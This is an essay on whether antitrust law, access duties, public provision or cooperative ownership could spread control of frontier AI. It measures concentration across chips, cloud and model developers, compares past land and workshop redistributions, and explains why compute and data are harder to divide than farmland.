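# Antitrust, Access Rules and Cooperative Ownership: Can Law Change Who Controls Frontier AI?

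## Who controls frontier AI now, and which laws might change it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and the systems that run on them, such as ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic. A developer first trains a model, building it from data and practice tasks, and then runs it for users, which is called inference. Both stages use compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

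Very few organisations can pay bills of that size, and economists dispute whether the market could support many more. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that market power of this kind becomes a form of private governance. A provider's contract terms and technical choices determine what research it permits, how long it keeps data and when it suspends an account, and the people affected can rarely negotiate. Legislators have faced a similar problem over the ownership of land and workshops, but any answer for AI has to start with who controls it now.

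### From chipmaking machines to chatbots

The supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon wafers. A current machine costs roughly $180 million. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025 and holds about 83% of the market for all chip-printing equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. It has also become the largest shareholder in Mistral AI, a French model developer at the other end of the chain, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine* (2026).

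Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, buy these machines. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That market includes chips for phones and televisions, and AI chips depend on TSMC even more. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, at about 90%, and Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92%. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

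Nvidia, an American company, leads in chip design. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, against 25.4% for Google, 4.6% for Amazon, 4.1% for AMD and 3.2% for China's Huawei. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* reports these figures with a warning that they are uncertain. The Indian Express' *Amazon and Google eat into Nvidia’s AI chip supremacy* puts Nvidia's market share at 92% in early 2026. The figures probably differ because the sources count different things. Google and Amazon put many of their chips into their own data centres and rent them out, so those chips may never be counted as sales. TSMC also supplies Nvidia's rivals, so a buyer who switches to one of them often still depends on TSMC.

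Most developers rent these chips from a cloud company that owns the data centre. Amazon took 26% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), which draws on data from the market tracker Synergy Research Group. Their combined share was 61%, down from 63% a year earlier in Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Newer firms that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave, have taken some of the share the three lost. SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI, reached about 3% in its first year of selling cloud services.

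Only about a third of that spending goes on AI, so cloud revenue is a rough guide to who owns AI chips. Epoch AI, which estimates chip ownership directly, found that five "hyperscalers", the very large cloud and internet companies (here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It is a coincidence that three firms' share of cloud spending is also 63%. Meta has no cloud business, so it is not one of those three.

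Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American model developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Chinese developers compete mainly with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

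Applications are the products that people use directly. OpenAI serves around one billion users. Its larger competitors have a different advantage, according to Marciniak, because they can build their models into the search engines, office suites or operating systems they already run, then use the data from that traffic to improve the next model. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), summarising a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that only a couple of firms are present at every layer of the chain, while ASML, SK Hynix and TSMC each stay close to the one step they dominate.

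### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index ranges from close to zero for a market of many tiny firms to 100², or 10,000, for a single seller. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 in the four-firm example.

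If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 and the index rises to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares (here, 2 × 20 × 10 = 400). American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated; under their 2010 guidelines the threshold was 2,500.

Akimitsu applied the index to each layer of the AI supply chain. The table shows those results alongside figures for foundries, chip design and cloud, calculated by squaring the newest published market shares.

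| What the index measures | Largest holder | HHI | Source of figure or shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging, 2025 | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Foundries, Q2 2026 | TSMC, 72.5% | about 5,350 | The Tribune |
| AI computing power shipped, by chip designer, Q2 2026 | Nvidia, 62.5% | about 4,600 | Hindustan Times |
| Cloud infrastructure, Q3 2026 | Amazon, 26% | about 1,340 | TelecomTV |
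| Frontier models, by developer, 2025 | many developers | about 490 | Akimitsu |
| Frontier models, by country, January to July 2026 | United States and China | about 5,539 | Akimitsu |

The cloud figure includes the smaller shares listed in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*, such as 4% each for Oracle and Alibaba. Akimitsu reports 1,410 for 2025, when the three leaders held a combined 63%.

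About twenty equal developers would produce an index of 490. The same industry's index is more than ten times as high by country, because grouping developers by country raises the index just as merging them would. Suppose ten developers each release a tenth of the world's frontier models. The index by developer is ten times 10², or 1,000. If five of them are Chinese and five American, the index by country is 50² + 50² = 5,000, although no firms have merged. If all ten also run their models on chips from one foundry, the index by foundry is 10,000.

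The developer index matters to customers who want to switch models. The country index shows how few governments have jurisdiction over most developers, but firms from the same country still compete with each other, and the 1,800 threshold has no legal meaning for countries. A high index at one layer indicates a risk that every developer could lose the same input at once.

The country figure of 5,539 is also provisional, because it rests on 23 models from part of one year. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's sample and American ones released 68. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000, which is still the equivalent of two and a half countries with equal shares.

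The 490 deserves more suspicion because it counts releases, so a minor laboratory's model weighs as much as OpenAI's best. Akimitsu also calculates an index of about 1,150 for July 2026 from traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. But that is only one platform, and its figures leave out people who open ChatGPT directly. If the five laboratories in Epoch AI's compute estimates were the whole field, their index would be about 2,200, which is above the American threshold. There are other laboratories, so 2,200 is too high for the whole market, but it does suggest that the frontier is a good deal more concentrated than a count of releases implies.

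A high concentration score also doesn't prove that a firm can overcharge or exclude anyone. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that concentration can rise simply because efficient firms win customers, and that finding out whether a firm has such power requires a study of the particular market.

### Ownership, access and direction

Market shares also don't show what the holder of a share can do with it. "Control" of AI covers three powers. Ownership means holding title to an input and collecting the returns. Access means being able to use the input on fair terms. Direction means deciding what to train and release.

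A 2026 deal shows that ownership of computing power, access to it and direction of its use can be split between companies. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year for the two, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The landlord is xAI, a rival model developer that is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX still owns the data centres, but Anthropic alone decides what to train in the space it rents. If SpaceX declined to renew the contract, Anthropic would lose both its access and its control over what is trained there when the contract ended.

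Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known independent developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The Indian Express notes that Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with chips and are also its two largest investors. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI takes part of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips.

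The owners of AI chips do not use most of them for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet its lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of that. The five leading developers together probably used under half of the world total. Much of the rest was used to select advertisements and social media posts, serve other cloud customers or run smaller models. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, so their share is growing.

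Even the legal ownership of AI chips is not always clear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria, because outside investors own part of some data centres through joint ventures and other data centres serve as collateral for loans. A law to redistribute ownership would first have to establish who the current owners are.

### The legal tools and a test for them

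Four kinds of law might shift some of this control. Antitrust law lets authorities block mergers, forbid a dominant firm from shutting out its rivals and, in rare cases, break the firm up. Access duties require the owner of an input, such as data or cloud capacity, to supply it to others on set terms, without changing who owns it. Under public provision, a government pays for compute and allocates it to researchers or firms by rules, not by price alone. Under cooperative ownership, users or workers own an enterprise, usually with one vote each, and the law can encourage this through taxes, credit and company forms. Marciniak's list of measures includes competition policy, interoperability, public research capacity and worker participation. Marciniak argues that competition enforcement is necessary but will not be enough without the other measures.

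The test for each law is which kind of control it would move, to whom, and at which layer. A hypothetical order making Amazon rent AI chips to small developers at the price it charges Anthropic would give those developers access at the cloud layer. They would gain direction over any model they could then afford to train, but not over Anthropic's models, and Amazon would still own the chips. A forced sale of Google's cloud business would instead transfer ownership to new shareholders, while every customer might keep renting the same machines on the same terms.

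The third part of the test may be the hardest to satisfy. Akimitsu argues that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are under foreign or state control, and that governments contest them with export controls and industrial policy instead. This is too broad as a general rule. ASML is a Dutch company and is subject to European competition law, though no court order can produce a second maker of EUV machines, and American officials have little influence over how TSMC is run. Chip design is an exception to Akimitsu's claim, because its concentration index of about 4,600 is far above the American threshold and Nvidia, the firm mostly responsible for that score, is subject to American law.

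## How law spread the ownership of land and workshops

Long before AI, reformers argued that law determines how many people own productive property, and that new laws can change the number. In the early twentieth century, a group of English Catholic writers turned this argument into a political programme called distributism, which aimed for a society in which most families own land, tools or a business. The British government in Ireland, and later the governments of Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, did much of this for farmland, so their results help test whether new laws can spread ownership.

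### The distributist argument

Distributism grew out of an encyclical, a papal letter on doctrine. In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists, but he also complained that a small number of very rich men controlled labour and trade. He argued that God had assigned no part of the earth to anyone and had left human industry and the laws of each people to set the limits of private possession. The law should therefore "induce as many as possible of the people to become owners". He wanted ownership to spread gradually, with employers paying enough to support a family and workers saving part of their wages to buy land. He expected this to divide property more equally, increase harvests (because people work harder on what belongs to them) and reduce emigration, provided that the state did not drain private wealth through excessive taxation.

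In *The Servile State*, Hilaire Belloc (1912) defined capitalism as a society in which a few people own the means of production and everyone is politically free. He thought this combination was unstable because people without property have to accept whatever terms the owners offer, and he believed only slavery, socialism or widely divided property could replace it. He predicted that reformers would aim for socialism, but that owners would refuse to give up their property and would instead agree to new duties towards their workers. The result would be a "servile state", in which the law compels people without property to work for those who have it and guarantees the workers a living in return.

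Belloc also argued that law had made the distribution of property in the first place. According to *The Servile State*, medieval cooperative rules limited what owners could do so that large properties could not absorb small ones. The Distributist Review's *Property as Key to Social Justice*, a digest of his later *Essay on the Restoration of Property* (1936), traces England's loss of small ownership to the destruction of the guilds and to the Statute of Frauds. This seventeenth-century act required written proof of title to land. Small farmers who held their fields by custom had no documents, so landlords could claim the fields. Historians usually put more weight on enclosure, which turned common land into private plots, but Parliament carried out much of that by statute too.

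The distributists disagreed about how much help small property would need once it existed. The playwright Bernard Shaw had objected that small properties would not stay small. G. K. Chesterton, in *The Outline of Sanity* (1926), replied that a man with half an acre may well have to sell to a neighbour with a hundred, but that a man with thirty acres has no economic reason to sell to a man with forty. Belloc was less confident. He listed seven ways unchecked competition concentrates ownership, starting with the lower overheads of a larger business and its ability to buy expensive equipment, and ending with the corruption of legislatures and courts. Chesterton's reply works for farming if a forty-acre farm produces little more per acre than a thirty-acre one. It is much weaker for trades where doubling the size of a business makes each unit far cheaper to produce.

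### Belloc's devices, and an American trial

Belloc's main tool was a tax that rose with the size of a holding. OnePeterFive, a Catholic magazine, quotes his plan for chain shops, which would put a small tax on owning two shops, a proportionately larger one on owning three, and so on until owning about a dozen became impossible. The owner would sell the surplus shops to other private buyers, not to the state.

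The Distributist Review's *The Differential Tax* applies the same idea to licences and land. In one example, a single licence costs $5, two cost $15 and three cost $50, so the average price per licence rises from $5 to $7.50 to almost $17. A sale of land from a small owner to a large one is taxed twice as much as a sale from a large owner to a small one. The essay insists that the revenue be used to set up new small owners, and predicts that this will be the hardest rule to keep because governments are always short of money.

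Belloc also wanted legal protection for small owners. According to The Distributist Review's *Distributism*, he proposed guilds "chartered and established by positive law" and small cooperative banks, since large businesses borrow more easily. Shaw had asked how anyone could distribute a large engineering works among its workers. Cecil Chesterton, G. K. Chesterton's brother, answered that such a works probably belonged to scattered shareholders already, and that the workers could hold the shares instead.

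OnePeterFive answers the charge that these measures are confiscation by arguing that property exists to supply the needs of human life, so the law may limit holdings far beyond those needs. It cites Pius XI, who in 1931 allowed the state to adjust ownership to the public good. That is still hard to reconcile with Leo XIII's warning about taxation. Belloc himself raised the practical objections: saving £100 out of £1,000 is far easier than saving £10 out of £100, workers might squander shares they were given, and the new owners could sell to a few buyers, concentrating ownership again.

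American states tried a tax very similar to the chain-shop tax. Indiana's law of 1929 charged $3 a year for a first store and up to $25 for each store beyond the twentieth. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1931, and more than half the states passed similar laws in that period. The chains closed many small shops and opened fewer, much larger supermarkets. Cheaper distribution was already pushing them toward larger stores, but a tax based on the number of shops also gives a company a reason to build bigger ones. Independent grocers gained little from the change.

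### Ireland: buying the landlords out

Distributists admired Ireland above all. *Property and Inheritance*, which argues for wider ownership as a counterweight to the state, cites rural Ireland as proof that a large class of small owners is possible.

In 1870 only about 3% of Irish farmers owned their farms. Parliament first regulated rents and evictions, and from 1885 it lent tenants the whole purchase price. The Wyndham Act of 1903 made sales attractive to both landlords and tenants. For example, a tenant who paid £20 a year in rent might agree to buy the farm for 22 times that sum, or £440. The state paid the landlord at once and added a 12% bonus, for a total of about £493. The tenant then repaid the state 3.25% of the price each year for 68½ years, which came to £14.30 a year, over a quarter less than the rent.

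By 1914 between two-thirds and three-quarters of Irish farmers had bought their land or were buying it. In 1923 the Irish Free State passed an act that compelled the remaining landlords to sell. *The Differential Tax* cites Wyndham's act as a forerunner but wrongly describes the bonus, which the Treasury paid to the landlord, as an offer from the large owner to the small one. Ireland spread ownership by using cheap public credit to make selling profitable for large owners, whereas Belloc's tax would have made it expensive for them to keep their property.

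*The Limits to Land Reform* (Guinnane and Miller, 1997) argues that the acts did little to raise farm productivity, partly because Irish tenants already had considerable security.

### Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

After the Second World War, three East Asian governments moved faster and paid landlords much less. Each capped landholdings, bought the excess and sold it to the tenants already farming it. The table gives rounded figures.

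| | Japan, from 1946 | South Korea, from 1950 | Taiwan, from 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an owner could keep | 1 hectare of rented land (4 in Hokkaido); nothing if absentee | 3 hectares, if the owner farmed them | 2.9 hectares of average rice land |
| Compensation | Cash and bonds at 1945 prices | Bonds worth 1.5 years' harvest | 2.5 years' harvest: 70% in bonds, 30% in shares of state companies |
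| Farmland transferred | More than a third | About a quarter, besides private sales | About a sixth, besides public land |
| Share of farmland under tenancy | 46%, falling to 10% | 65%, falling to 8% | 40%, falling to 17% |

South Korean tenants had typically paid about half their harvest in rent. Under the reform, they paid 30% of a normal harvest each year for five years and then owned the land. Many landlords expected the law and sold to their tenants early. Those who waited received bonds that wartime inflation made nearly worthless. Inflation also made Japanese landlords' compensation nearly worthless. Taiwan's bonds kept more of their value because they were linked to crops.

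Japan's American occupiers pressed for the reform, but more than 10,000 village committees carried it out. Each committee had five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers, and decided which fields changed hands. A 1952 law dealt with Belloc's worry about resale by keeping a limit of about three hectares on most farms and requiring official permission to transfer land. Decades later, these restrictions made it hard for efficient farmers to expand.

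These reforms greatly reduced tenancy, but their effect on yields is much less certain. Harvests rose in all three countries, but so did the use of fertiliser and better seed. Oliver Kim and Jen-Kuan Wang's *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950–1961* compares townships that the reform affected to different degrees. Rice yields rose where the government sold off public land that had belonged to the Japanese, but not where it broke up private estates, although more people in those townships moved into manufacturing. Tenants in all three countries farmed the same small plots before and after the reform, so there was no obvious reason for output to jump.

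### Ceilings that owners evaded

India's states also passed laws limiting landholdings, mostly in the 1950s and 1960s. The laws took years to come into force and contained many exemptions. Landowners used the delay to register fields in the names of relatives, servants and people who did not exist. In *Land Reforms in India* (1996), P. S. Appu, a former Indian official, estimated that governments had redistributed less than 2% of the cultivated area.

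In West Bengal, secure access to land on fixed terms helped sharecroppers more than a right to ownership that officials could not enforce. From the late 1970s, the state's officials registered sharecroppers, which protected them from eviction and limited the landlord's share to a quarter of the crop if the tenant supplied the inputs. Landlords kept title to the land. Abhijit Banerjee, Paul Gertler and Maitreesh Ghatak (2002), in *Empowerment and Efficiency*, credited the programme with about 28% of the state's later growth in farm productivity.

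In the Philippines, a 1988 land reform law let corporate estates give workers shares instead of land, much as Cecil Chesterton had proposed for Armstrong's engineering works. Hacienda Luisita, a sugar estate belonging to the family of President Corazon Aquino, chose this option in 1989. The workers were to receive about a third of the company's stock over thirty years, in proportion to the days they worked. The family's side kept the other two-thirds and made every decision about the estate, so the workers' shares gave them no control. In 2011, after long disputes and a strike in which seven people died, the Supreme Court ordered the company to hand over about 4,900 hectares to some 6,300 workers.

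### Do small farms yield more?

Leo XIII's prediction of bigger harvests resembles a later finding about farm size. In 1962 the economist Amartya Sen drew attention to Indian surveys in which small farms produced more per hectare than large ones, and researchers have since found the same pattern in many poor countries.

The usual explanation is labour. Suppose an extra day of weeding adds 3 kilograms of rice to the harvest, but hiring someone for the day costs the equivalent of 5 kilograms. A large farm that relies on hired workers won't pay for the weeding. A family with no other work that day will do it themselves and gain the 3 kilograms. Families also need no supervisor. If this explanation is right, moving land from large farms to small ones raises total output, which makes redistribution much easier to defend.

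Some economists think the apparent productivity advantage of small farms is partly an illusion. Small farms may have better soil, and farmers may misjudge their harvests. In *Land Productivity and Plot Size*, Sam Desiere and Dean Jolliffe (2018) compared Ethiopian farmers' estimates with the weighed crop from a sample of each plot. Small plots appeared more productive by the farmers' estimates but not by the weighed harvests. In *Are There Too Many Farms in the World?*, Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig (2022) found that yields in India first fall as farms grow, then rise once farms are large enough to use machinery well.

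Farms with a high yield per hectare can also provide a low income. If two people harvest 3 tonnes from a one-hectare farm and five people harvest 25 tonnes from a ten-hectare farm, the small farm produces more per hectare (3 tonnes against 2.5) but less per worker (1.5 tonnes against 5). Tasso Adamopoulos and Diego Restuccia (2020), in *Land Reform and Productivity*, estimated that the Philippine reform cut average farm size by 34% and output per farm worker by 17%. Small farms are most advantageous where labour is plentiful and machines are scarce, as in East Asia in 1950, and their advantage shrinks as wages rise.

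### Workshops in Emilia-Romagna

No government has redistributed workshops on the scale of these land reforms. The best-known case of widely owned industry, the Emilia-Romagna region of northern Italy, developed mostly through new firms. *The Emilian Model* (Brusco, 1982) describes districts where hundreds of small companies share the work of a single industry. In knitwear, one firm designs a jumper and finds buyers while others knit, dye or sew it. A knitting workshop needs only its own machines, and it can keep them busy by taking orders from several clients. The district gains many of the advantages of a large factory while its firms remain separately owned.

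Italian law favoured small firms in ways that Belloc would have recognised. Firms with the legal status of artisan received cheaper credit and had lighter obligations. A framework law of 1985 generally reserved that status for owners who worked in the business and employed no more than 18 people, or 9 if they made goods in series, with some allowance for extra apprentices. Firms also formed consortia to guarantee one another's bank loans, artisans' associations kept their members' books, and the regional government of Emilia-Romagna paid for centres that supplied technical and market research. The region also has many cooperatives, which have statutes of their own.

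Researchers disagree about how independent these firms were. In *Lean and Mean* (1994), Bennett Harrison argued that larger companies were buying up leading firms in the districts and directing many of the rest through their orders. A subcontractor with one customer owns its machines but has little say over what they make. Since 1994, many districts have lost firms to foreign competition, and company groups have grown in those that survived.

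### What made redistribution workable

Land suited these laws because it can be physically divided. A ten-hectare estate can be split into ten farms that each still grow rice. In Japan and South Korea, dividing the land was largely unnecessary because landlords had already rented out their estates in small plots, so the law only had to change who held the title. Knitting machines can also be spread among many owners, since one machine is enough for a workshop. Armstrong's works could not be split up this way, and for such assets the law could divide only the shares.

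Land also lasts, so the Irish state could lend over 68½ years with the farm as security for the whole period. A loan on an asset that wears out in five years has to be repaid in about five, which means much larger annual payments for a buyer with no savings.

The new owners mostly knew how to use their property. Irish and Japanese tenants had chosen their seed and worked their fields for years, and many workshop founders in Emilia-Romagna had learned their trade as employees. Local institutions supplied what small owners could not provide for themselves, such as irrigation, credit or a route to market.

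Enforcement depended as much on politics as on how the laws were written. Landowners cannot move their fields abroad, but they can hide their holdings under other people's names if officials cooperate, as happened in India. Landlords in Japan faced an occupying army. Those in Taiwan faced a government that had arrived from mainland China and had few obligations to them, and those in South Korea faced a rival regime in the north that had already given land away. Irish landlords were politically stronger and got a much better price for their land.

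For ownership to stay widespread, the new owners also had to keep what they received. Russia's privatisation in the 1990s shows how fast wide ownership can disappear when the asset is a claim that people can sell. In 1992 the government gave every citizen a voucher they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers for quick cash, and within a few years managers and financiers controlled most of the large firms.

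### Magnifica Humanitas and the goods of the digital economy

In May 2026 Leo XIV took up Leo XIII's subject for the age of AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*. He starts from the "universal destination of goods", the Catholic doctrine that the goods of the earth exist for the use of all people and that private property is always subordinate to this purpose. He extends it from soil, water and air to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. He argues that keeping these in a few hands, without adequate sharing and access, contradicts the doctrine.

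Leo XIV asks the companies that set the terms of digital life to accept independent checks, disclose how their algorithms work, give equitable access to data and offer people a way to challenge decisions. He wants everyone to have access to the technologies and to the education needed to use them, and he wants taxation, social protection and industrial policy to correct the imbalances that concentrated wealth creates. He also questions a distribution of power in which some people can train AI models and others are only subjected to them. He credits unions and cooperatives with great improvements in working life, but thinks they are no longer enough on their own.

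Leo XIII wanted the law to increase the number of owners, while Leo XIV asks mainly for access and a say in decisions. Leo XIV comes closest to Leo XIII's concern when he discusses data. He argues that its ownership cannot be left solely in private hands because many people help produce it, but he proposes managing it as a common or shared good rather than dividing it among many private owners.

In these passages he does not specify which companies would have to provide access, to whom or at what price. He also leaves open whether shared data would belong to a state, a cooperative or some new body, and whether data centre owners would have to rent out their chips. Before they could transfer any land, Japan's reformers had to settle the equivalent questions of which landlords had to sell, how many hectares they could keep, what the buyer paid and which committee decided.

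## How compute and data differ from land and workshops

Japan's village committees could give a tenant a hectare of rice land and expect roughly the same harvest from it the next year. Compute and data differ from land in ways that would soon complicate a law to spread their ownership. Compute becomes much less useful for training when it is split among many owners, and it becomes outdated within a few years. Data, unlike a field, can be given to a new holder while the old one keeps it.

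### What happens when firms divide a training budget

Developers measure a language model's progress by its loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
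- D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is partly unpredictable. The fit put it at 1.69.
- A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model. A (about 406) sets its size and a (0.34) sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^b is the penalty for having finite data, with B at about 411 and b at 0.28.

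The two penalties together make up the reducible loss, which more resources can remove. Training a model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four more to calculate how to correct the parameters. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²² operations (Epoch AI, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, 2025).

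With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a bigger model only by using less text. If the developer balances the two well, both penalties shrink together as compute grows, and the reducible loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power ab/(a + b). This exponent is about 0.15 with these values.

If ten equal firms split one budget, each has a tenth of the compute, and its reducible loss is 10^0.15, or about 1.4, times that of the undivided run. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.25. With a tenth of the compute, it would be about 0.35, and the total loss would rise from 1.94 to 2.04.

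That is only 5%, but undoing it takes a lot of compute, since halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times as much. Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability, and a small difference in loss can separate a model that usually fails at a task from one that usually succeeds.

Ten small farms can produce as much rice as one large farm on the same land, because their harvests add up. If ten firms divide a training budget, each gets a worse model than the one they could have trained together. The ten models will have mostly learned the same things, and there is no simple way to merge them into the better model. The firms could instead pool the compute, train one model and take a copy each, but they would have to agree on what to train.

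A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can train a model that is far more than a tenth as good. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute trains at the scale the leader reached 17 months earlier. Copying the leader's methods can narrow the gap further. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in 2026.

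Inference is much easier to divide among firms than training. If ten firms each have a tenth of the chips, each can serve roughly a tenth of the users, as long as it has enough chips to hold the model. Large operators still have some advantage because they can keep their machines busier.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The 2022 formula no longer describes frontier AI because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the most important way of improving models since late 2024. In this method, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Newer models also use more compute when they answer because they write out long chains of reasoning first. The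 figure of 1.4 therefore illustrates the penalty for dividing pretraining, but it can't predict how much worse a divided 2026 model would be.

Reinforcement learning makes training easier to divide among separate machines. Much of the compute goes into generating attempts at problems, and the machines that generate them don't need to be in constant contact. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect gathered attempts from more than 800 scattered machines. Epoch AI says these machines used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model.

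Longer reasoning makes firms less equal. Two firms with identical copies of a model will get different results if one can afford a hundred times as much computation per problem. Firms with less compute will therefore get less out of an open-weight model, even though everyone can download it.

Training on a larger scale also improves models less reliably than it once seemed to. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had found through experiments. Unlike Japan's tenants, who already knew how to farm, a firm that received chips by law would still have to learn how to use them well, and the companies that know how keep much of that knowledge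 secret.

### What a frontier run costs

The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which follows Epoch AI's estimates to July 2026. The figure covers wear on the hardware and electricity used during the run, but not salaries, which Epoch AI put at 29–49% of development costs in a 2024 study of earlier models. That study also forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

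Most research compute goes on other things. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

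The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A firm with only enough compute for a frontier training run would have none left for the experiments needed to work out how to do it. Denain and Wu expected firms behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leader. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

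A data centre costs far more than any single training run. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates its capital cost at $35 billion.

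### Why a redistributed cluster loses value

The annual cost of a data centre depends heavily on how long its chips last. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year. That would rise to $13 billion if the chips and other computing equipment lasted three years, and fall to $7 billion if they lasted seven. Epoch AI's cost model includes about $24 a year for every $100 spent on servers and about $13 for every $100 spent on the building. For land, it includes only the return the money could have earned elsewhere, because land does not depreciate.

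The Irish land purchase scheme would work badly for an asset like this. On the terms of the Wyndham Act, a buyer who borrowed $1 million would repay $32,500 a year for 68½ years. At the same interest rate, a buyer whose asset lasted only five years would have to repay about $217,000 a year. A cooperative buying chips would therefore need a large income from its first year.

Chips lose some of their value through wear. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite a 54-day training run for Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, which had 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them caused by chip or memory faults. Chips lose more of their value because newer ones come out. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since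 mid-2024.

If both trends held for three years, the largest site would have about 35 times today's record computing capacity and 12 times the power, so it would do roughly three times as much work per watt. A South Korean tenant who received a hectare in 1950 still had a hectare in 1980, but if a government gave today's largest cluster to a cooperative, within three years the cooperative would own only about a thirty-fifth of the record capacity, even if every chip still worked. It would also be paying for about three times as much electricity as the newest site to do the same work.

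Old chips keep some value because they can run smaller models, and developers can sometimes combine them with new ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained models on two generations of its own chips at once and matched the performance of runs on a single type.

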